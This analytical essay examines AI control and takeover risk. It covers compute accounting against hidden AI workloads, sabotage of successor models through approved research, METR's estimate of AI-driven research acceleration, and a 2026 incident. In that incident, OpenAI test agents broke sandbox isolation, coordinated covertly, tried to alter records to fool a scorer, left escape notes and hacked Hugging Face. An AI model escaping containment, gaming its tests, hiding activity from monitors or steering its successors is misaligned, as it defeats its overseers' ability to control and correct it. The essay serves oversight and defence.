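A prototype at Google DeepMind reviews coding agents asynchronously and passes suspicious cases to people. According to Fortune, the company has used it to analyse about one million tasks. That is enough to learn a lot about false alarms and common mistakes, but we can't calculate what share of tasks the prototype reviews without knowing the total.

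The three companies are hard to compare for the same reason. One might count messages, another sessions and a third tasks. Suppose a company monitors 900 short sessions of 10 actions each but leaves out 100 long sessions of 1,000 actions each. It covers 90 percent of its sessions but only about 8 percent of its agents' actions. Long sessions also give an agent the most time to do harm, so a coverage figure is useful only if the company states the unit and describes what it leaves out.

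### Balancing the compute account

Even a well-defined coverage figure includes only activity that the company knows about. If an unmonitored copy runs without appearing in the list of sessions, the company can truthfully report that it monitors 100 percent of them. Compute accounting starts from the hardware instead. Every accelerator is doing something at every moment, even if it is only waiting, so over any period the following has to hold:

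capacity = declared training + declared inference + idle time + unexplained remainder

The company can measure each term in accelerator-hours, or as the average number of accelerators in use. An invented company with 100,000 accelerators might have this account for one day:

| Entry | Average number of accelerators |
|---|---|
| Declared training | 55,000 |
| Declared inference | 30,000 |
| Idle time | 13,000 |
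| Unexplained remainder | 2,000 |
| Capacity | 100,000 |

The account is informative only if the company measures idle time separately. If it labels all leftover compute as idle, the unexplained remainder is always zero. Monitoring also needs its own declared entry, since the monitors are models running on accelerators.

Most of a remainder of 2,000 accelerators will probably be broken machines, gaps in the records and experiments that somebody forgot to register. But an AI could be using some of them, and the size of the remainder limits how much it could run unnoticed. If 8 accelerators can run 50 agent sessions in parallel, 2,000 could run 12,500 agents. Even when the accounts match to within 2 percent, the number of agents running unnoticed could therefore be more than 40 percent of Anthropic's 30,000.

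In Greenblatt's worst case, an AI secretly uses 25 percent of the company's compute. The table compares this with two much smaller amounts of unaccounted-for compute, using the same hypothetical training run as before, in which a leading company uses 100,000 accelerators for 100 days.

| Unexplained share | Accelerators | Agents they could run | Time to do a hundredth of the training run | Time to do the whole run |
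|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 200 | 1,250 | 500 days | 137 years |
| 2 percent | 2,000 | 12,500 | 50 days | 14 years |
| 25 percent | 25,000 | 156,250 | 4 days | 400 days |

With a quarter of the accelerators, an AI could train a model that rivals the company's own in little more than a year, and could run many smaller experiments meanwhile. With 2 percent, it could not train a leading model from scratch in any useful time. It could still do a great deal of planning and research, or it could modify an existing model, which usually takes much less compute than training a new one. Its 2,000 accelerators would also be faster and better connected than anything an escaped copy could put together from household devices.

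A company that can account for its compute to within 2 percent should notice the loss of 25 percent, provided that it can trust its records. In Greenblatt's worst case, the AI can also tamper with any code in the data centre, which might include the software that keeps those records. The company therefore needs at least one measurement that doesn't depend on that software, such as electricity use. If 25,000 accelerators recorded as idle were actually busy, they would draw 17.5 megawatts at an assumed 700 watts each, and a separate meter would show far more power use than idle machines need. If the AI took compute time from declared jobs instead, those jobs would finish later than expected.

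Smaller amounts are harder to see, but the company can find some of them by averaging the daily remainder over many days. Suppose that random errors, unrelated from one day to the next, make the remainder vary by about 2,000 accelerators around zero. Averaging over 100 days shrinks these errors by a factor of √100, or ten, to about 200. A hidden project that used 1,000 accelerators throughout would then stand out, at five times the usual error. Averaging doesn't shrink constant errors, such as machines that the company always miscounts, so staff have to track those down one by one.

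Compute accounting is therefore good at detecting large uses that last for weeks, such as a secret training run, but poor at detecting an unmonitored copy that runs on a few machines for an hour. The company has to rely on blocking and quick alerts for such short uses. Accounting also works better on smaller pools of machines. If the company kept a separate account for the 4,800 accelerators that run its agents, a 2 percent error would be 96 accelerators, enough to run 600 hidden agents in that pool, compared with 12,500 across the whole company.

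Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents describe monitoring and access controls in fairly dense detail, including automatic checks on compute utilisation, the extent to which accelerators are in use. These checks could reveal that machines are busy when they should be idle, but a full account of compute also has to match the work to a declared job. OpenAI's estimate of monitoring costs suggests that it can measure how much compute individual types of work use, which is part of such an account. Its August description of its safeguards gives no figure for unexplained compute. Even a rough figure would help outsiders judge how much compute might be available to a rogue deployment.

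Good compute accounts would also change Greenblatt's ranking, which depends mostly on how severe a rogue internal deployment could be. If a company can reliably rule out hidden use of more than 2 percent of its compute, the most severe version becomes much less plausible, and the smaller ones are less clearly worse than an escape. The accounts would not make it less plausible that an AI influences its successors through its assigned research, because all the compute it used would be recorded as declared training or inference.

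## When AI improves AI through approved research

A misaligned AI could take the improve-first path without a hidden training run. A company that uses AI agents to develop its next model has already given them hardware, data and an approved reason to use both. A misaligned agent could use its assigned work to influence what its successor learns, or to weaken the safeguards that the company will later apply to the successor.

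Comparing compute use with declared work would reveal no discrepancy, because the company has declared all the work. An honest agent and a misaligned one asked to write training examples for the next model may use the same machines for the same number of hours and differ only in the examples they write. Weight security doesn't help either, because nobody copies the weights, and training alters them with the company's permission. The company then deploys the successor itself, perhaps with more access than its predecessor had. It therefore has to rely on reviewing the agents' work, checking the training data and testing the successor.

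### Checking work, data and successors

Automation changes both how much review a company needs and how much it can do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI development needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed records of their work and a company can monitor them continuously in a way employees would not accept. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, and staff who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge to spot errors.

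Chan and colleagues also suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because its progress is harder to measure. This also makes sabotage of safety research harder to notice. Somebody will look for the cause if a new model does worse than expected on a coding test, but nobody has an expected score that would show when a safety method works slightly less well than it could have.

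Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If total human review time stayed the same, a change that once got 40 minutes would now get five. AI reviewers can do much of the reading, but preferably they should not be copies of the model that wrote the code.

A company can also repeat a random sample of its agents' experiments. Suppose agents run 10,000 experiments a month and a misaligned AI falsifies 20 of them. If people independently repeat 2 percent, the chance of including at least one false result is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Repeating 10 percent raises the chance to 88 percent. But if the AI needs only one false result, a 10 percent sample has a 10 percent chance of including it. The company should therefore always repeat the experiments it uses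 to decide how to train or safeguard its next model.

The company can check training data before it can do any harm. It can record which person or model produced each part and look most closely at the parts that agents wrote. It can also train two small models, one with a doubtful batch of data and one without, and compare their behaviour, although some effects might appear only in larger models. Chan and colleagues note that AI-generated data is becoming more important to AI development, so there will be more of it to check.

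Tests of the successor are the last chance to find a problem before it joins the work. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the successor has a hidden goal, and the tests would expose such a goal 60 percent of the time. If an honest model always passes, a model that passes still has a 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4 percent, chance of having a hidden goal. That is a high risk for a model that will help build the next one. The tests are also less trustworthy if the predecessor helped write or grade them, so the company should keep some that the predecessor never worked on.

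There may be little time for such tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that pace, a two-month test of one model could still be running when the next one finishes training.

Almost nobody outside the companies knows how well these checks work. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. They suggest that companies recheck old work to count the errors reviewers missed, and also track attempts at subversion, the permissions that AIs hold, and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions.

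### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

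METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes findings that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

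Considering all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

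If AI accounts for only part of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI is less than twofold. If the earlier pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, then AI adds 0.8 and other causes add 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). The table repeats the calculation for the other two figures.

| Current pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI |
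|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The calculation assumes that AI's share is 80 percent in every row and ignores any help that AI gave before October 2025. On the scale of *AI 2027*, which leaves out growth in compute, an overall speed-up of 1.7 would be a multiplier of roughly 2.3. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says METR found an acceleration that *AI 2027* had not forecast to occur until early 2027.

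METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as more information arrived. Rodriguez describes how, if the acceleration continued, two years of progress might take one year, then six months, then three months. If the halving continued, all the steps after the first would together take only one more year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A bottleneck that METR missed could keep it from compounding.

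According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. But researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" in that direction. For now, AI mostly assists people, who can therefore still notice when something looks wrong.

However, an assistant can influence research without working alone. Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who said the company had found very promising directions because people can give Claude ten ideas and see which ones work. If Claude tests ten ideas and recommends two, a person may choose between those two and never look at the other eight. Reviewers should therefore sometimes check the rejected ideas.

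Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining publicly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help others speed up their own AI development. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

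Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. That check could have shown whether safety work was getting enough compute to keep up with the faster research.

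### Anthropic's own measures and the sceptics

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, although people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This may not matter much if the models are honest, but a scheming model could have reasons to understate its role. People or another company's models should therefore rate at least a sample of the work.

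Employees' impressions suggest far greater gains. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into them.

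In METR's 2025 trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster. They used much older models, so the trial is weak evidence of how much Claude helps today, but it does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) made a similar criticism of the company's staff survey. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR later estimated that this had happened.

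A 12-fold speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller speedup overall. If AI makes 44 percent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job takes 0.56 + 0.44 / 12, or about 0.6, of its original time, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the job would be only 1.8 times as fast. But if the AI also did half of the remaining 56 percent at the same 12-fold speed, the job would be about 2.9 times as fast. That remaining work includes much of the human review, so a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to cut that review.

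Kwa used Anthropic's code figures instead of surveys to estimate how much AI increases researchers' output. If each new line is as useful and as concise as older code, an eightfold increase in lines of code implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer or less useful. Progress also depends on compute, so doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

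Anthropic's official estimates have stayed closer to METR's. In August it publicly reported an acceleration of less than twofold, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low, yet still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the acceleration threshold in its safety policy met, partly because of what it expected from future models.

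The philosopher Toby Ord offers the strongest objection Rodriguez has seen to METR's benchmark figure. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord calculates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than theirs.

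Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders cannot judge that evidence. They can use public data to partly check the comparison with other developers. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but said he came away convinced.

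METR also acknowledged that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the current one look more impressive than it is. The measurements mostly cover tasks whose answers are easy to grade, so harder, messier work may have sped up less. The evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is fairly convincing, but the size of the speedup is much less certain. Even at Ord's 1.4, an AI that contributes to the research could also influence it.

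### Ability without evidence of intent

These figures show that an AI inside a leading company is becoming able to help build a stronger successor. They are not evidence that Claude has misaligned goals or would misuse that position, since an honest AI that helps with research could produce the same rise in benchmark scores. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low.

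Acceleration could still make internal control more valuable. In the invented comparison of the two paths, undetected steering had a 0.4 chance of producing a much stronger AI. If AI-assisted research raises that chance to 0.8, the risk of an improve-first takeover doubles from 0.010 to 0.020. Halving the chance of undetected steering then reduces the total risk by 0.010 instead of 0.005, even though the AI is no more likely to scheme.

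The company may also be late to notice that its research has sped up. Anthropic warned investors in an October filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. According to Zinner, it added on 2 November that this had already happened. Anthropic also warned that it could lose sight of some processes as Claude does more of its work. A company that waits for confirmed acceleration before strengthening review may therefore start too late.

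### The objection to strict containment

Some critics worry that strict containment makes an improve-first takeover more likely by keeping powerful models out of public sight. A company that considers a model too dangerous to release can still use it for research. It also has commercial reasons to keep the model internal, since this reduces legal liability, leaves more compute for research and gives rivals less to copy. If alignment remains unsolved and accidents are bound to happen, these critics would prefer them to happen early and in public. Early accidents would involve weaker models, which would probably do less damage, and a visible disaster might persuade people to act before a stronger model takes over.

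The critics have a point about what the public can see. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

However, a developer that released a model would probably still use it for research, so the release would add the risk of accidents outside the company to the existing risk of an improve-first takeover. Public use would also reveal little about whether the model sabotages its successors, because customers don't ask it to train new models. And a disaster might lead to panic or bad laws instead of better safeguards.

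A company can also contain its models without keeping them secret. It can let outside evaluators examine how it uses them internally and publish more of what they find, as METR's assessment did to a limited extent. The objection therefore supports openness about internal use more than it supports weaker containment. It is strongest against a company that treats containment as a substitute for alignment and keeps giving the contained model more of its research work.

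### Security code written by AI

An AI can also use approved work to undermine weight security. Software controls who can read the weights, measures how much data leaves, and records who approved each change. Chan and colleagues report that AI already generates half of Google's new code. If agents also write or maintain a company's security software, a misaligned agent could weaken that software long before anyone tries to take the weights.

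Weight security would raise no alarm at that point, because no weights would have moved. A later model might use the flaw to escape, or a human thief might find it first. Internal control therefore also matters on the escape-first path, because reviewing code now may prevent a later model from escaping.

Banning AI from all security work would also have drawbacks. Rodriguez mentions that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A company could let agents search for flaws and suggest repairs, but allow only people to work on the small amount of code that most directly protects the weights.

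The company should also record which model wrote each piece of security code. If it later finds that a model was misaligned, it can review everything that model wrote without searching the whole codebase. Reviewers can fix a flaw without establishing whether it was deliberate, so the review also protects against ordinary mistakes.

In the invented example, better weight security cut the chance of the weights leaving from 0.10 to 0.05, which reduced the risk of takeover by 0.0025. If there is a one in five chance that flawed AI-written code cancels this improvement, the average chance of the weights leaving is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06, and the reduction in takeover risk shrinks to 0.0020. Careful human review of the security code could recover up to 0.0005, so part of the weight security budget should fund it.

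## When agents act outside but their weights stay inside

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's computers broke into another company's systems, in the best-documented AI incident of the year. The published investigations do not report that weights left OpenAI or that an agent tried to make itself more capable, so the incident follows neither the escape-first nor the improve-first path. It is therefore a test of whether the two paths cover what AI agents do, and whether safeguards chosen with those paths in mind would have helped.

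### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, and relied on isolated environments to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves.

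The agents got past their isolation and started an unauthorised message board on a shared internal service. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

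OpenAI's report concludes that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, and thought an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers. In Sabin's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them. On either explanation, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take power.

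OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Staff investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
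| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI did not react until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research machines | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the attack |

The June alert led staff to the right test, and they found that agents were using the service as a message board. But the leaders in charge of incidents still didn't understand why the messages mattered when they approved repairs in early July. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default.

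Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents' activity inside its research systems, which had played no part in the attack. During the investigation, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials and heard that it already had. Hugging Face had therefore shut the attackers out a week before OpenAI knew they were its own agents.

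### What stayed inside

OpenAI reports that agents took data from other organisations and gained control over OpenAI's own machines, but it does not report that they copied any weights. Wijk and colleagues don't report this either, although their investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes copying weights to an outside server as something a model could do after leaving its sandbox, not as something that happened.

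The agents may have come closer to the weights after the attack on Hugging Face than during it. On 19 July, they obtained credentials for several internal services and administrator control of the research machines. OpenAI doesn't describe this as access to weights, but it evidently did not want to rely on its existing protections. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research model and its close relatives. It then moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies in their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. For takeover risk, this less publicised break-in may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face, because control of the developer's own machines is useful for both escape-first and improve-first takeover.

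Neither report describes an agent that tried to retrain itself or build a successor. But the agents that took control on 19 July regained administrator access with material that earlier agents, running on a different model, had left behind. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions.

Training had a similar effect without any agent intending it. Some tasks rewarded models for reaching their goal with tools they weren't supposed to use, and OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. A company can therefore pass on its agents' bad habits by accident. None of this amounts to an improve-first takeover, and it can happen before any agent can plan one.

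The other known incidents of 2026, including the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations, also involved actions over a network. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got onto the internet and published its test results on GitHub, despite instructions to keep them private. In September, another OpenAI model reached the internet during training.

### The off switch

An agent that works remotely sends out commands and receives results, and the commands are tiny compared with a weight file. Suppose 700 agents send commands of 1 kB each. With an egress limit of 10 MB/s, a 1 TB model would take 28 hours to leave, but each agent could send 14 commands a second. Even the 1.6 kB/s limit that RAND suggests for SL4 allows each agent one command about every seven minutes. That lower limit would have greatly slowed the July attack, but a patient AI could still get something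 done.

A system that watches for weights leaving would have had nothing to detect in July. Compute accounting would also have found little, because the agents ran in a test that OpenAI had started and could declare in full.

Because the weights stayed inside, OpenAI could still switch the agents off. The agents needed OpenAI's accelerators for every decision in the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. If the model had also been running elsewhere, ending the runs at OpenAI might have changed very little.

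OpenAI had stopped the test by 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. Staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. A developer needs a complete list of where its models are running to be sure that it has stopped them. Compute accounting would help it compile that list, since even a forgotten copy uses accelerators.

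### The replay and the September response

Being able to switch off an agent is of little use until somebody notices what it is doing. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came eleven days after they returned to the internet. According to Business Today, when OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity to its expanded monitors, they raised an alert after about 30 minutes, more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face.

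If the decision had taken the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rules allow, the test would have stopped about an hour after the escape. That would have protected Hugging Face with more than a day to spare.

However, OpenAI ran this test itself, when it already knew what the agents had done. The same monitors might be slower to detect an unfamiliar attack. A replay also measures only detection, and OpenAI's failures in June and July were partly failures to act on what staff had seen.

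The September incident is better evidence because it happened while the new system was in use. A person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes, down from eleven days. But one quick response doesn't show how many similar cases the monitors miss, or how quickly people would respond to a model trying to avoid their attention.

### Network isolation

An agent inside a network with no outside connection can't attack another company or send its weights out. Network isolation is therefore part of both weight security and internal control. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says that tests like ExploitGym should be run on systems completely cut off from the internet.

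OpenAI had not cut off internet access completely because agents needed to install software and some tasks required web pages. It gave them limited access through internal services, which turned out to be the weak point. It has since prohibited even indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a cached service for certain tasks, and put two independent layers of network isolation around that work. A company could go further by copying in everything a test needs before it starts. This would be inconvenient, but seems worth it for tests of hacking ability.

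Partial isolation is less reliable when there are many agents, and the July test involved at least tens of thousands. Suppose that 30,000 agents each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. On average only three would get out, but with a message board those three could tell the rest how they did it. Isolating agents from one another therefore matters about as much as isolating them from the internet, because it stops the few that escape from helping hundreds more do the same.

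Cotra told Sabin that concentrating only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if they have the same motives. Her argument applies most strongly to software barriers, where a more capable agent can find more flaws. It applies less to physically disconnected systems, but a company can't do most of its research on those. Isolation is therefore easier to achieve in short tests than in the everyday work through which an improve-first AI would influence its successor.

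### Whether this is a third path

Acting from inside would be a separate path to takeover if an AI could seize power while running on its developer's computers, without copying itself out or becoming much more capable. It could certainly cause a disaster that way. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have had much worse consequences. But causing a disaster is not enough for a takeover, and it would give the developer a strong reason to switch the AI off. To keep power, the AI would have to remain unnoticed, make people unwilling or unable to stop it, or move its weights out after all.

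A very capable AI might manage to stay on the company's hardware, but it would probably have become that capable there, which is the improve-first path. For a less capable AI, acting outside the company makes more sense as preparation for an escape, because it could find hardware, money and accounts before its weights leave.

In the invented comparison of the two paths, an escaped copy had a 0.5 chance of surviving. If preparation raises this to 0.8, the risk of an escape-first takeover grows from 0.005 to 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008, and better weight security prevents 0.004 of it instead of 0.0025. Internal control still prevents more, at 0.005 on the improve-first path. Weight security would prevent more than that if an escaped copy's chance of growing strong enough exceeded 0.125, compared with 0.2 without preparation. The comparison still understates the value of internal control, since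 monitors might also catch the AI while it prepares.

The July agents made little progress toward anything like this. They controlled machines outside OpenAI, but the Hugging Face servers they took over processed datasets and may not have had the accelerators needed to run a large model. Neither investigation describes agents looking for a place to run copies of themselves.

An AI on the improve-first path has less to gain from acting outside the company. The company's accelerators are better than any it is likely to steal, so it would mainly want things it can't get inside, or can't get without supervision: private storage, a way to talk to other agents, money, or a rival developer's research. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents used someone else's account on an outside service to store credentials and other files. But each action outside gives another organisation a chance to notice,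 as Hugging Face did. An AI whose plan depends on staying trusted for months would be taking a considerable risk for a little extra storage.

Acting outside is therefore better understood as a step that an AI might take on either path, though it is more useful on the escape-first one. Because an AI can act outside while its weights stay inside, a company that knows where the weights are knows only whether it can still stop the AI. To find out whether the AI is already doing harm, the company has to monitor what its agents do and which systems they can reach.

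### What accidents can show about deliberate takeover

The July agents were trying to get a passing grade, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether an AI would try to take power. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI considers the case an outlier, caused by impossible tasks, long runs and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but better instructions would do much less to restrain an AI that was only pretending to follow them.

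The unusual conditions only partly explain this behavior, because the first known attempts of this kind, in May, came during training on much more routine work. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet, could not open the files it needed and tried to break through to the internet to get them. Companies often give agents broken tasks by mistake, and OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to catch every one.

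The attack is better evidence of what AIs could do in a deliberate takeover than of whether they would want to take over. The agents found previously unknown flaws, kept the attack going for days and built on one another's discoveries. An AI that wanted power could use the same skills. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in, although agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

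Some agents even risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. This matters because Greenblatt's roadmap suggests that AIs whose copies cooperate well have more reason to wait inside the company. The July agents cooperated better than one might have expected from copies that OpenAI had tried to keep apart. But they got into conflicts even while sharing an immediate goal, cheating the scorer, so we can't assume that they would keep cooperating on a secret plan for months.

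The detection times are probably the finding that applies least well to an AI planning a takeover. These agents overloaded an internal service and left tens of thousands of messages behind. At least a fifth of those studied showed clear interest in altering their own records, but in the cases investigators saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. An AI planning a takeover would have good reason to do less and to hide more of what it did. That caution would slow it down and give monitors more time, but a company shouldn't expect an alert within 30 minutes.

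There is also some doubt about the evidence. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, find these limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident.

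In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one. If later agents become better at hiding what they do, a year without known incidents could mean that containment has improved or that nobody is noticing the failures.

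## How company safety frameworks weight the two

OpenAI strengthened many of its internal safeguards only after its agents had attacked another company. A safety framework should settle which safeguards are needed before such an incident. It is a company policy, usually public, that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. A framework can guard more against one takeover path than the other without mentioning either. For example, a company that protects its weights once a model can help build a biological weapon is probably worried about theft. A company that monitors its agents more closely once a model can speed up AI research is worried about what those agents do inside the company.

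It also matters when a safeguard is required. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 and had no plans to release. The Indian Express lists it among the models that sped up Anthropic's research. A safeguard required only for a release would never apply to Model 2 if it stayed internal, however it affected its successors.

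### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a model at Critical opens new ones. The framework requires safeguards before deployment at both levels, and also during development at Critical.

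Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High in any category needs stronger security controls, including protection of its weights. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The framework therefore applies before release, and it treats hacking ability as the main reason to worry about a misaligned model inside the company.

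In the self-improvement category, a model reaches High when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The framework then requires security safeguards, but it doesn't require a review of what the model does to its successors. Security makes sense if the fear is that a rival will steal the model and use it to speed up its own research, but it does little to address the improve-first path.

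Critical self-improvement means fully automated AI research. One sign of it is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, it would now have to take four. Doubling the speed of research would only cut the time to ten weeks, well short of the threshold. If OpenAI reached the threshold, it would have to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards.

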